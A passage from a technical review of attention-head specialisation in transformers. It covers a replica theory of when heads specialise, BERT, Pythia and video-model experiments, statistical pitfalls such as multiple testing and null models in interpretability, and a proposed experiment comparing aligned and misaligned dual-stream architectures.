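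In the simplest version, one part of the signal is constant and the other flips its sign at random between sequences. Suppose the signal is (1, 2) in half of the sequences and (1, −2) in the rest, and the other tokens score about 0. A head with direction (1, 0) always gives the right token a score of 1. A head with direction (1, 1) gives it 3 in the first case and −1 in the second, so it favours the right token only in the first case. A second head with direction (1, −1) favours it only in the second. The flipping part is therefore useful only if different heads handle the two cases.

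Catteau and colleagues describe the outcome by how well each head's direction lines up with the two parts of the signal. With two heads, there are three possible states:

| State | Constant part | Flipping part | Do the heads differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | both heads aligned equally | neither head aligned | no |
| Different but unspecialised | both heads aligned equally | neither head aligned | yes, in directions unrelated to the signal |
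| Specialised | both heads aligned equally | heads aligned in opposite directions | yes, in a useful direction |

The state that training reaches depends on the amount of data per dimension, $\alpha=N/D$. With a strong enough weight penalty, the heads stay identical until $\alpha$ reaches a critical value. Above it, they move apart along the flipping direction, and the test error starts to fall faster. This change is a phase transition, meaning that for very large $D$ the error curve has a sharp kink at the critical value.

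The middle state appears when the penalty is weak. The heads then begin to differ before they have learned anything about the flipping signal, because they fit accidents of the training sequences, and this delays real specialisation. Their attention patterns would differ too, so an index like Kerce and Fox's would rise. **Heads can therefore have different attention patterns without having different jobs.**

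When the signal has several varying parts of different strengths, the heads learn the strongest first and need more data for each weaker one. Catteau and colleagues saw a similar order when they trained a small transformer on artificial sequences in which some earlier positions mattered more than others.

The theory also connects the amount of data to the timing of specialisation. Let $m$ be a small alignment with the strongest varying direction, and let $C$ measure how sharply the loss curves downwards as $m$ grows from zero. When the penalty is strong, the training objective changes by about

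$$\tfrac12(\lambda-\alpha C)\,m^2$$

so aligning with the signal pays off once $\alpha$ exceeds $\lambda/C$. If the network instead trains on a constant supply of new sequences, the alignment grows in proportion to $e^{C\tau}$, where $\tau$ is training time. It starts from a tiny random value of about $\eta/\sqrt D$, where $\eta$ is the scale of the starting weights, so it takes a time of about $\log(\sqrt D/\eta)/C$ to become noticeable. The same $C$ determines both thresholds. Heads that appear suddenly during training may therefore do so because the model has finally seen enough data.

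The derivation uses a method from statistical physics and assumes replica symmetry, which Catteau and colleagues have not proved for this kind of problem. However, simulations with 2,000 to 6,000 dimensions agree well with the predictions.

### From the theory to BERT

Catteau and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in small BERT models with four layers of eight heads. They trained the models on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 text sequences, with five seeds for each size, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run. To measure specialisation, they checked how often a head attends most to a word's grammatical parent, such as a subject's verb, in 1,000 grammatically annotated newspaper sentences. The main score is the single best head's score over all relations.

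The score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, together with abrupt changes in the loss. A similar rise occurred at each of four learning rates. Catteau and colleagues acknowledge that finite-size experiments cannot establish a true phase transition, but they think the results strongly suggest one.

The results match the theory only loosely. The main score comes from one head, so a rise shows that some head has learned to track grammar, not that several heads have divided the work. The scores for the four most frequent relations also rose at about the same dataset size, whereas the theory predicts separate thresholds for signals of different strengths. This could still fit the theory if the four relations are about equally easy to learn, but the experiment doesn't confirm the predicted sequence.

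If specialisation depends on a data threshold, comparing two architectures at one dataset size could be misleading. A constraint might lower the threshold, so that the constrained model has specialised heads while its dense baseline needs a little more text. More data would then make the difference disappear. The BERT runs also varied more between seeds near the threshold, so a chance difference is most likely to look like an effect there. Kerce and Fox's comparison is therefore worth repeating with more text.

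### Specialised heads that still mix features

In March 2026, Sagitova and colleagues studied how heads change during training on the same task. At first, all heads move together towards the average signal, and they separate much later. In one example with 10,000 dimensions, the shared movement starts at a training time of about 1 and the separation starts at about 10. The heads then learn the varying parts of the signal one after another, from strongest to weakest.

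When a signal has three varying parts, heads with ordinary softmax attention each learn a combination of all three, with a plus or minus sign on each part, rather than a single part. There are eight such combinations, so eight heads can take one each. Each head is then specialised but still responds to three features, so specialised heads can be polysemantic even in a model this simple. Someone reading the heads would still have to separate those features.

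Sagitova and colleagues also found a change to the architecture that largely avoids this. Ordinary softmax normalises each head separately, so every head has the same share of the output, even on sequences where it has nothing to contribute. Their alternative, Bayes-softmax, adds up the exponentials over all heads and normalises once:

$$\text{weight on token }\ell=\frac{\sum_h e^{\,k_h\cdot x_\ell+b_h}}{\sum_{\ell'}\sum_{h} e^{\,k_{h}\cdot x_{\ell'}+b_{h}}}$$

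Here $b_h$ is a learned constant for each head. Suppose two heads, both with a constant of 0, score two tokens. The first head scores them 3 and 0, and the second scores both 0. With ordinary softmax, the first head puts 95% of its weight on the first token and the second puts 50% there, an average of 73%. With Bayes-softmax, the first token gets 91%, because the second head has little influence.

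With this change, each head tended to learn one part of the signal. In a test with images of handwritten digits, ordinary heads learned blends of several digits, while Bayes-softmax heads learned distinct digits. This is a good example of an architecture making heads easier to interpret, and there is a theory of why it works. It lets heads compete for influence, whereas the dual-stream transformer isolates them. The network is also much simpler than a language model, with one layer and no feed-forward blocks.

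### Matching heads between runs

Which head learns which combination depends on the random starting weights, so comparing two runs requires working out which heads correspond. Bali and colleagues did this for 26 model configurations, with 2 to 12 layers and 7 million to 124 million parameters. They trained 1,210 models in total, with 50 runs of each configuration except for two versions of GPT-2 small, which had five runs each.

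Bali and colleagues pick one run as the anchor and compare each of its heads with every head in the same layer of another run. They keep the best match and average over the other runs. For head $h$ in anchor run $m$, the stability is

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\ \max_{j}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\!\big(A^{m}_{h}(p),\,A^{n}_{j}(p)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $P$ is a set of 100 prompts, and $A^{n}_{j}(p)$ is the attention pattern of head $j$ in run $n$ on prompt $p$. A head scores 1 if every other run has a head with an identical pattern.

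In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The least stable layer was near the middle in the other deep models too, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Letting heads match heads in other layers raised the scores only slightly, and most of the best matches still came from the same or a neighbouring layer.

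A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret because taking the maximum inflates the score. Suppose the heads in two runs are unrelated, and their similarities are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. The average similarity is 0.5, but the highest of eight averages 0.73, and the highest of 16 averages 0.76. A stability of 0.70 could be no better than chance, or much better, depending on how similar unrelated heads usually are. The number of heads per layer also affects the score, so comparing a model with six heads per layer to one with 16 would be unfair.

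The formula also allows several heads in one run to match the same head in another. If one run has three previous-token heads in a layer and another has only one, all three get a perfect score, although the runs differ. Pairing the heads one to one would reveal this difference, though Bali and colleagues regard not having to pair them as an advantage.

For a similar reason, measured stability depends on how much the heads in a layer resemble each other. When all the heads in a layer have similar patterns, any of them is a good match for any other, so distinct heads will tend to score lower even if training is equally repeatable in every layer. This may help explain why Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers are both the least stable and the most distinct from the other heads in their layer.

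Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step, made heads more stable. The gains were clear in models with 8 or 12 layers and in all models without feed-forward blocks, but small in shallow models that had these blocks. Weight decay hardly affected prediction. The gains in stability resemble the theory above, in which a stronger weight penalty removes the state where heads differ only by fitting noise.

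Sharpness could also explain the gains. In the earlier example of two heads looking back over four tokens, quadrupling the attention scores lowered the cosine from 0.93 to 0.57 without changing which tokens either head preferred. Larger query weights sharpen attention in the same way, and Bali and colleagues found that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.84 in eight-layer models. Weight decay may raise the score partly by keeping attention softer, so it would help to compare the runs at the same attention entropy.

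Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that feed into it. This is plausible, since different sets of heads can add up to the same total. But they measured the two with different scores, so the size of the difference doesn't mean much.

### When heads form and where

Some aspects of head specialisation repeat between runs much more closely than others. Trott studied previous-token heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott scored each head by its average attention to the token just before the current one, and used the highest-scoring head to represent each run. In all four sizes, this score began to rise after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every run explained 95% of the variation. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and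 reached a higher peak.

The location of these heads varied much more. In the smallest model, the best previous-token head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott found almost the same split for the head that attends most from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated". This head formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every run, but was in layer 3 in about half of them and layer 4 in the rest.

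These two findings may not be independent. The clarifying word always came just before the noun, so a previous-token head would do well on this test. When Rivière and Trott added words in between in the main run, as in "marinated kind of lamb", one of the two top heads attended mainly to "of". Still, both results suggest that when a job appears in training is more repeatable than which layer it appears in. Kerce and Fox's observation that good pronoun heads cluster in layers 3 and 4 concerns location, so it especially needs checking in other runs.

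### A census of heads in video models

In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) tracked every temporal head in a video diffusion transformer through nine training runs, with three seeds for each of three model sizes. This type of model generates video by gradually removing noise. Some of its attention heads work within a single frame, while temporal heads move information between 16 frames at the same place in the picture.

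They measure how concentrated a head's attention is with a rescaled entropy:

$$\text{concentration}=1-\frac{\text{average entropy}}{\ln 16}$$

A head that attends equally to all 16 frames scores 0, and one that attends to a single frame scores 1. Attending equally to four frames gives 0.5. Ha and colleagues count a head as selected if it meets two conditions:

- **A bend.** The head's concentration over training fits a line with a bend better than a straight one, by more than random variation would explain. They judge this against 20,000 simulated curves and correct for the number of heads.
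- **A rise.** Its concentration is more than 0.1 higher at the last checkpoint than at the first.

They preregistered this rule, meaning they wrote it down before seeing the results it would apply to. The only results they had already seen were from two runs of the 760-million-parameter model, which they used to develop the rule.

| Parameters | Temporal heads | Selected in each run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
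| 306 million | 256 | 17, 10, 21 | 4–8% |
| 760 million | 448 | 16, 23 | 4–5% |
| 1.03 billion | 588 | 75, 26, 23 | 4–13% |

The small shares come mainly from the second condition. In the four runs that Ha and colleagues analysed most closely, the test for a bend would have kept 226 to 496 heads by itself. They warn that this test probably passes too many heads, so they don't rely on it alone.

The table leaves out the third run of the middle-sized model because the checkpoints that all three runs share end at step 38,000. The rule selects 15, 81 and 16 heads in the three runs when applied to those checkpoints. The run with 81 has 23 in the table, so the count for a single run can fall by more than two thirds depending on which checkpoint is the last one included.

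Averages over all heads hide these changes. In one run, the average concentration fell from 0.25 to 0.11 across all heads but rose from 0.26 to 0.49 in the 16 selected heads. Some of that rise is guaranteed, because Ha and colleagues selected heads whose concentration had risen. Still, the run shows that a model's average entropy, which Kerce and Fox report, can suggest that attention is becoming more diffuse while a few heads are becoming much sharper.

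Ha and colleagues examined the attention maps of 34 of the selected heads. In 20 of them, each frame ended up attending mainly to itself, and in 13, mainly to a neighbouring frame. Both patterns appeared in each of the two runs they examined.

### Why the overlap is misleading

Ha and colleagues then asked whether two runs select the same heads. One run selected 16 of 448 heads and another selected 23, so they would share an average of $16\times23/448\approx0.8$ heads by chance. They shared five, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Two runs of the largest model also shared more heads than expected by chance.

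This looks like evidence that training gives particular heads particular jobs. Splitting the numbers by location shows otherwise.

| Heads compared | 760 million: shared (expected) | 1.03 billion: shared (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 (0.8) | 9 (3.3) |
| First block only | 5 (4.0) | 6 (5.7) |
| All other blocks | 0 (0.3) | 3 (1.6) |

The first block of the 760-million-parameter model has 16 temporal heads. Each run selected eight of them, and the two runs shared five, close to the four expected by chance. The overlap across the whole model exceeds chance because both runs selected many heads from the first block, not because they selected the same heads within it. Ha and colleagues confirmed this with a broader test that ranks heads by how much their concentration rose. All nine pairs of runs agreed better than chance, but none passed the preregistered threshold when the first block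 was left out.

Even a head selected in both runs may do something different in each. Head 15 in the first block attended mostly to the next frame in one run and mostly to the previous frame in the other.

To test whether the selected heads matter, Ha and colleagues zeroed ten of them in one run and generated 32 videos. They measured quality by warp error, which is higher when consecutive frames don't match after accounting for movement. The error was 0.0285 in the intact model, 0.0257 without the selected heads and 0.0254 without ten random heads. So removing either set of heads did no measurable harm, and the selected heads were no more important than the random ones.

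That doesn't show that the heads are useless, because warp error depends strongly on how much the picture moves (the rank correlation within each condition was about 0.91). Removing the selected heads reduced motion by a quarter, which would lower the error even if the videos got worse. The random heads were also mostly in later blocks, so they weren't a close comparison. Ha and colleagues conclude that their experiment neither establishes nor refutes a causal role for the heads.

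### Head numbers and the need for several runs

The lack of agreement on particular heads is expected because head numbers are arbitrary. A standard attention block sums its heads' outputs, so swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model unchanged.

Head numbers mean slightly more in a dual-stream model with independent mixing. Head 3 writes to the same slice in every layer of such a model, so swapping it with head 5 leaves the model unchanged only if the whole slices are swapped in every layer at once. Someone comparing two such models should therefore match entire slices across all layers, whereas the layers of a standard transformer can be matched separately. Matching the constrained models layer by layer could miss structure they share.

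Matching heads correctly still leaves the differences between runs. The two 1.03-billion-parameter video runs have the same architecture and training settings apart from the seed, yet one has 75 selected heads and the other 26. Had one of them included a constraint, it would have been very tempting to credit the constraint with tripling the number of specialised heads. Kerce and Fox's comparison of 12 good pronoun heads with 7 is a smaller difference, and it comes from one run of each model. The video counts use a different measure, so they can't show how much pronoun heads vary between seeds. **Only repeated runs of both the constrained model and its dense baseline can show that.**

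## Telling specialisation from chance

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested each small region of the brain separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If 10,000 regions do nothing and each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten regions will appear active.

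Searching for specialised attention heads carries the same risk, because researchers score dozens or hundreds of heads and report the ones that stand out.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a prediction, can look just as sensible on a randomised model. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations, can score well on random activations. Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders can too. The paper lists the same problem for methods that intervene on the network, such as circuit searches and causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a simpler algorithm.

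In the paper's own example, an untrained copy of BERT was run on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The correlations were no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The harder cases are results that are much better than chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

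The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state exactly what they are explaining, report how uncertain the answer is, and compare it with null models, in which the claimed structure is absent by construction. They run the same method on $B$ null models and count how many score at least as high as the real one:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\ T_b\ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B+1}$$

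$T$ is whatever score the method produces. If 3 of 100 null models match the real score, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. The added 1 keeps $\hat p$ above zero, so with 20 null models the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Sentiment probes on trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer could the test distinguish their results from those of probes on 100 untrained copies. Part-of-speech probes passed the test only in the middle layers. An untrained network still carries each word's identity from layer to layer, which is enough to guess a lot about grammar and sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its lead over the untrained copies did grow in the later layers. Pythia-160M passed the test when probes predicted a place's location from its name. Its last layers clearly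 beat those of copies with trained word embeddings but random layers.

Beating a random network is still a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose heads A and B both detect a signal, and the model gives the right answer if either is active. An explanation that names only A predicts the model's behaviour perfectly, and so does one that names only B. As with backup heads, removing one at a time won't show what each head contributes. But activating A when the signal is absent makes the model give the answer, which shows that A can produce it alone. The same test works for B.

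### The best of 36 heads

Kerce and Fox's pronoun result, for example, comes from picking the best of many heads. The best head scored 48.3% in their constrained model and 46.9% in their standard model. These percentages probably correspond to 70 and 68 correct answers out of 145. That total is five times the stated 29 cases, so Kerce and Fox may have scored each case five times in slightly different conditions. Even if all 145 cases were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points, compared with an observed difference of 1.4.

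In the dual-stream paper, Kerce and Fox give a range of 25% to 30% for the dense baseline. That doesn't match this standard transformer, whose reported heads range from 4.8% to 46.9%, so the two baselines may be different models. Any comparison of 48.3% with 25% to 30% should also mention that the best head in this other unconstrained model reaches 46.9%.

If the test has only 29 independent cases, a model with no pronoun specialist could easily have a best score of 48%. Suppose that all 36 heads in the model have a true accuracy of 30%. Each head then has a 3% chance of getting 14 or more cases right, and the chance that at least one does so is 66%. On average, the best head gets 14.1 right, or 48.6%. With 145 independent cases, the best head would average only about 38%, and a score of 48.3% would be strong evidence that the head's true accuracy is above 30%. So it matters a lot whether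 the 145 are separate cases or repeats of the same 29.

Real heads have different accuracies, and they tend to make the same mistakes because they read the same sentences. The calculation only shows how large the effect of selection can be.

Picking the constrained model's five best heads also inflates the 36-point gap between them and the standard model's heads at the same positions. Under the assumptions above, the five best heads in one model would average about 43%, while the heads at the same positions in a second, equally good model would average 30%. Selection alone would create a gap of only about 13 points, so the heads at those positions probably differ. But head numbers are arbitrary, so this difference shows only that the two models' pronoun heads are in different places.

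The constrained model's higher stability is also weak evidence, because it rests on three sentence pairs. The constrained model scored higher on all three, but that would happen one time in eight if the models were equally stable and each pair were a coin toss.

### Choosing heads on one half of the data

To remove the selection effect, researchers can choose the heads on one half of the data and report their scores only on the other half. In the example with 36 equal heads, the best one would average 56% on the 15 cases used to choose it and 30% on the remaining 14. Both versions of a sentence pair, such as the key before the box and the box before the key, should go in the same half, or the second half will contain near-copies of sentences used to choose the heads. With only 14 cases, the final score would have a standard error of about 12 points, so a reliable test of pronoun heads needs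 hundreds of sentences.

Comparing two halves can also show whether a measurement is precise enough to rank heads. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) removed the part of each head's output that points in the same direction as the head's value vector for the current token. They measured how much this changed the model's loss on two separate sets of 64 documents, then compared the heads' rankings.

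| Model | Agreement on the effect of removal | Agreement on how closely outputs and values align |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.80 | above 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.99 |

The numbers are rank correlations, so 1 means both halves rank the heads identically. Alignment is almost perfectly repeatable, but the effect of changing a head is not. In Pythia-160M, the differences between heads in a single half are more noise than signal. A researcher who ranked its heads by the damage from changing each one on 64 short documents, and called the top few specialists, would probably choose different heads on a second sample.

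This kind of noise can also hide a real relationship. Even if a head's alignment perfectly predicted its true effect in Pythia-160M, the correlation measured on one half of the data would be only about $\sqrt{0.42\times0.99}\approx0.65$. A low correlation between attention patterns and ablation effects is therefore weak evidence that attention is uninformative, unless the effects are repeatable. Noise may also help explain why Basavaraj and Kumar found a correlation of 0.49 between the effect and a corrected version of alignment in an early run on Pythia-160M, but only 0.19 in a later one. They changed several other things between the runs, so they can't say how much each factor contributed.

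### Correcting for the number of tests

A researcher who tests 36 heads at the 5% threshold should expect 1.8 false positives on average if no head is specialised. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 84%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with 36 heads each needs a p-value below 0.0014. In the example with 29 cases, a head would need at least 17 correct answers, or 59%, to count as better than 30%. The Holm procedure gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that fails to meet its threshold.

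Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of even one false positive. Controlling the false discovery rate is a looser standard that limits the expected share of false positives among the heads a researcher accepts. The usual procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the second smallest with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on, then accepts everything up to the last one that passes. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.02. Bonferroni and Holm accept only the first, while the false discovery procedure accepts the first four.

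The looser standard is reasonable for listing candidates, where a few mistakes do little harm. *Start Making Sense(s)* used it to test whether heads attend to the word that clarifies an ambiguous noun more than they generally attend to the previous word. The test covered every head at every checkpoint, and 11 heads in Pythia-410M passed. This is good evidence that some heads do more than attend to the previous word, but a claim that one particular head is the pronoun head needs the stricter standard.

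The count has to include every test the researcher ran, including those that found nothing on other tasks, layers, checkpoints or measures. This is hard to check afterwards, which is a good reason to set the rule in advance, as Ha and colleagues did for their video models.

### Null models for heads

A correction for multiple tests is reliable only if each p-value comes from a suitable comparison. The main null models for attention heads keep different things fixed, so they rule out different explanations.

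| Null model | What stays the same | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | architecture and text | the pattern comes from the architecture or the text alone |
| Shuffled labels | model, text and attention | the head scores well without using the property in question |
| Random sets of heads | number of heads in each layer | changing any heads would have the same effect |
| Randomly regrouped channels | all the activations | any group of channels would look equally specialised |

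Trained heads usually pass a comparison with untrained weights easily, because ordinary training also produces specialised heads. The comparison is more useful for catching scores that the architecture guarantees. For example, independent mixing puts heads' outputs at right angles even without training. Each architecture therefore needs its own untrained copy.

Swapping labels can help show whether a head finds antecedents or just attends to nouns. Suppose every test sentence has two nouns, and a head attends most to one of them 96% of the time without preferring the right one. It will score 48%, and it will still score 48% if the researcher swaps the labels so that the wrong noun counts as the answer. A head that finds antecedents would score much lower after the swap. Swapping labels within each sentence is a stricter test than shuffling them across the whole test set, which could make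 the "right answer" a word that neither head would attend to.

The index that Kerce and Fox use for specialisation could have a similar control, with shuffled attention weights in place of shuffled labels. For each text, the researcher would shuffle each head's weights among the tokens it can attend to, then compute the cosine between heads. The heads' attention would stay equally sharp but no longer serve any function. The index could still be high, because sharp attention alone can produce a high value. If each of two heads puts all its weight on one random token out of 100, they will put it on the same token 1% of the time, and their index will average 0.99.

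Cosines can also overstate alignment, because a model's vectors often point in broadly similar directions. In Pythia-6.9B, Basavaraj and Kumar found an average cosine of 0.340 between a head's output and its own value vector at the same position. With the value vector from a random earlier position, the cosine was still 0.198, or 58% as large. Across nine models, this background similarity accounted for 48% to 63% of the apparent alignment.

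Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested attention heads in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B that supposedly find the relevant part of an image. They ranked heads by how much attention each sent to that part, using 12 versions of the score, and took the top 100 under each. For comparison, they drew random sets with the same number of heads from each layer.

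The first test was steering, which forces the chosen heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four. The steering score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the right picture, minus that probability when they attend to a wrong one. The best of the 12 sets of chosen heads scored 0.17, but individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84. None of the 12 was significantly better than its random sets. An earlier study had compared its heads with a single random set, so almost any heads could have looked impressive or useless depending on which random set was drawn.

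The other test stopped the heads from attending to the image, and here the choice of heads did matter. Blocking the two best sets lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more on images that showed the answer than on unrelated images. For random sets, the difference was almost zero. Both of the best sets came from scores based on attention from the words in the question. None of the sets based on the last word of the prompt beat its random sets. The rankings were very repeatable, since two halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads, but this repeatability does not establish what the heads do.

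Kadir and Sonntag report that only those two sets remain significant after Holm correction for 12 tests, but the other ten could not have passed. They compared each of the two sets with 250 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/251, or 0.048 after multiplying by 12. They compared each of the other ten with only 20 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048 before any correction. Two of those ten also came from the attention of the question's words and beat all 20 random sets, so their failure is not evidence against their heads. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which tests whether a model depends on single directions in its activations, avoids this problem by using 500 random directions for eight main tests. Its smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, which stays below 0.05 after correction.

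**Randomly regrouped channels.** Even if a few heads do most of the work, the division into heads may not be the reason. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, checked this in ViT-B, an image classifier with 12 heads per layer. The heads in a layer output 768 numbers in total, 64 each. For each image, they estimated how much every number contributed to the predicted class and added up the contributions within each head. They then measured how unequal the 12 totals were, using the Hoyer index:

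$$\text{sparsity}=\frac{\sqrt{12}-\lVert c\rVert_1/\lVert c\rVert_2}{\sqrt{12}-1}$$

Here $c$ is the list of totals, $\lVert c\rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values, and $\lVert c\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 when all heads contribute equally and 1 when only one contributes. If three heads contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the index is 0.70.

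Melander and colleagues repeated the calculation after randomly assigning the 768 numbers to 12 groups. The real heads scored only slightly higher than the random groups, and the difference was well within the variation between images. They conclude that heads are "minimally specialized" and that the important channels are spread across them.

That conclusion goes too far, because heads with separate jobs could still have a low index. If one head always handled colour and another always handled edges, both might contribute to every image. Variation between images is also the wrong standard for judging the difference between real heads and random groups, because even a small difference would be reliable if it appeared in nearly every image. Comparing the two image by image would show whether it does. The random groups were still useful, because without them some readers would have taken any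 inequality between heads as specialisation. If a constraint keeps heads apart, real heads should exceed random groups by more in the constrained model than in its dense baseline.

### A head that passed every test but one

Statistical tests can show that a pattern isn't due to chance, but the researcher can still be wrong about its cause. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) searches GPT-2 small for heads that detect whether the current word has appeared before. It compares them to Bloom filters, which are compact records of a set that never miss a member but sometimes raise false alarms, and do so more often as they fill up.

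Four of the 144 heads attended 51 to 146 times as strongly from a repeated word to its first occurrence as from a new word to a random earlier position. All four had p-values far below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/144. None of 10,000 random groups of four heads had an average ratio as high, and an untrained copy of the model had no such heads.

Head 0 in layer 3 seemed to be the best example. Its false alarms increased with the number of distinct words in the text, and the formula for Bloom filters fitted the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.99. But the texts with more distinct words were also longer. Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens and varied only the number of distinct words. The head raised a false alarm for every new word, even after only five distinct words, just as ordinary comparison heads did. Balogh reclassified it as a head that attends to all the earlier text.

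Correcting for multiple tests could not have caught this mistake, because the curve was real but its explanation was wrong. Similarly, a head that seems to track pronouns might instead be responding to the distance between two words or the number of nouns in the sentence. Varying one of these factors while holding the others fixed would show which one the head responds to.

The new label may understate how specialised the head is. In the first experiment its ratio was 51, whereas a head that attended equally to all the earlier text would have a ratio of about 1. The later experiment counted a false alarm whenever the head sent more than 10% of its attention from a new word to the earlier text. A head that attends to repeats but spreads its attention widely when there are none would produce a false alarm every time.

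One of the three remaining heads still follows the Bloom filter formula, with an $R^2$ of 1.0, but the curve has only five points and the last three are all at 100%, so a formula with two adjustable numbers would almost certainly fit it. The other two heads almost never raise false alarms, even with 180 different words, which is good evidence that they detect repeats, although they don't behave like a small Bloom filter that fills up.

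All four heads are highly specialised when measured by their attention patterns, but not when measured by ablation. When Balogh replaced their outputs with averages, perplexity rose by 9.3% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13.0% on sentences without one. If the heads only detected repeats, perplexity should have risen more on the sentences with repeats.

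## An experiment that separates architecture from other causes

Existing comparisons change several things along with the constraint, so they can't show which change matters. This section proposes an experiment to isolate the constraint. Researchers would train several versions of a small dual-stream transformer from scratch, measure how specialised the heads are in each, and then test how much a sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds to an explanation of them.

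### Other causes to rule out

| Possible cause | How it varies in existing work | What the proposal does |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 13.4 to 22.2 million across Kerce and Fox's four models | adds a constrained model of equal size |
| Final loss | 1.81 to 2.10 in the same models | adds a dense model with matched loss |
| Head size | 128 down to 32 in the head-count test | uses eight heads of width 64 throughout |
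| Normalisation | by slice in the constrained models, probably not in the standard one | normalises by slice throughout |
| Added losses | on in one of Kerce's two supervision models | trains every version with and without |
| Optimiser | two different learning rates in the dual-stream paper | gives every version the same tuning budget |
| Data | vocabularies of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000, and one to three passes | uses the same tokens in the same order |

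The last two rows are partly a reporting problem. Kerce and Fox give a learning rate of 0.0005 and six heads in the main text of the dual-stream paper, but 0.0003 and eight heads in the appendix. A single learning rate might also suit one architecture better than another, so it would be better to tune the rate separately for each version, with the same number of trials and with seeds used only for tuning.

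Parameter count and loss are harder to hold fixed because the constraint removes weights and usually raises the loss. Controlling for them requires separate comparison models.

Every model would have six layers, a width of 512, dense queries and keys, and two streams. The token stream should not be frozen, because freezing it would prevent heads from copying what other heads wrote, even with dense maps, and the constraint would have much less to keep separate. A single stream wouldn't work because the feed-forward blocks would carry content between the slices that heads copy from.

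### Four versions of the model

The versions (or arms) differ in how the value and output maps connect the slices of the token stream to the heads.

| Arm | Connections | Weights per map |
|---|---|---|
| Dense baseline | every slice to every head | 262,144 |
| Aligned | each slice to one head | 32,768 |
| Misaligned | each slice to an eighth of every head | 32,768 |
| Loss-matched dense | every slice to every head, with narrower feed-forward blocks | 262,144 |

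The aligned arm is Kerce and Fox's independent mixing. The misaligned arm is the most important control. A simple example of it has two heads of width two, where head A handles the numbers A1 and A2, and head B handles B1 and B2.

| Arm | Slice 1 connects to | Slice 2 connects to |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | A1, A2 | B1, B2 |
| Misaligned | A1, B1 | A2, B2 |

In both arms, each map has two blocks of four weights, whereas a dense map has 16 weights. In the aligned arm, only head A writes to slice 1, and in later layers only head A copies from it. In the misaligned arm, both heads write to slice 1 and both copy from it, so head B can copy what head A wrote. **The two arms have the same number of weights, but only the aligned arm keeps the heads separate.** Specialisation should appear in both arms if having fewer weights causes it, but only in the aligned arm if separation causes it.

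The misaligned blocks have to cut through heads, because connecting slice 1 to all of head B and slice 2 to all of head A would only rename the heads. Reordering heads can make the weights look very different without changing what the model computes. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026), shuffling whole heads in three language models lowered the cosine similarity of their attention weights from almost 1 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

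Each head has 8,192 weights in both arms, but heads in the misaligned arm are more flexible. Only a weighted average over positions separates a head's value map from its output map, so the head's effect depends only on the product of the two maps. In the aligned arm, a head's two 64 × 64 blocks multiply into a single 64 × 64 matrix, which has 4,096 independent numbers. In the misaligned arm, a head's weights form eight pairs of thin blocks, and each pair multiplies into a 64 × 64 matrix of rank 8. Each of these matrices has 8 × (64 + 64 − 8) = 960 independent numbers, which makes 7,680 per head.

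So the misaligned arm is almost twice as flexible as the aligned one. A second misaligned arm, with 16 smaller blocks, would have 3,840 independent numbers per head, slightly fewer than the aligned arm. If the aligned heads are more specialised than those in both misaligned arms, flexibility is unlikely to be the reason.

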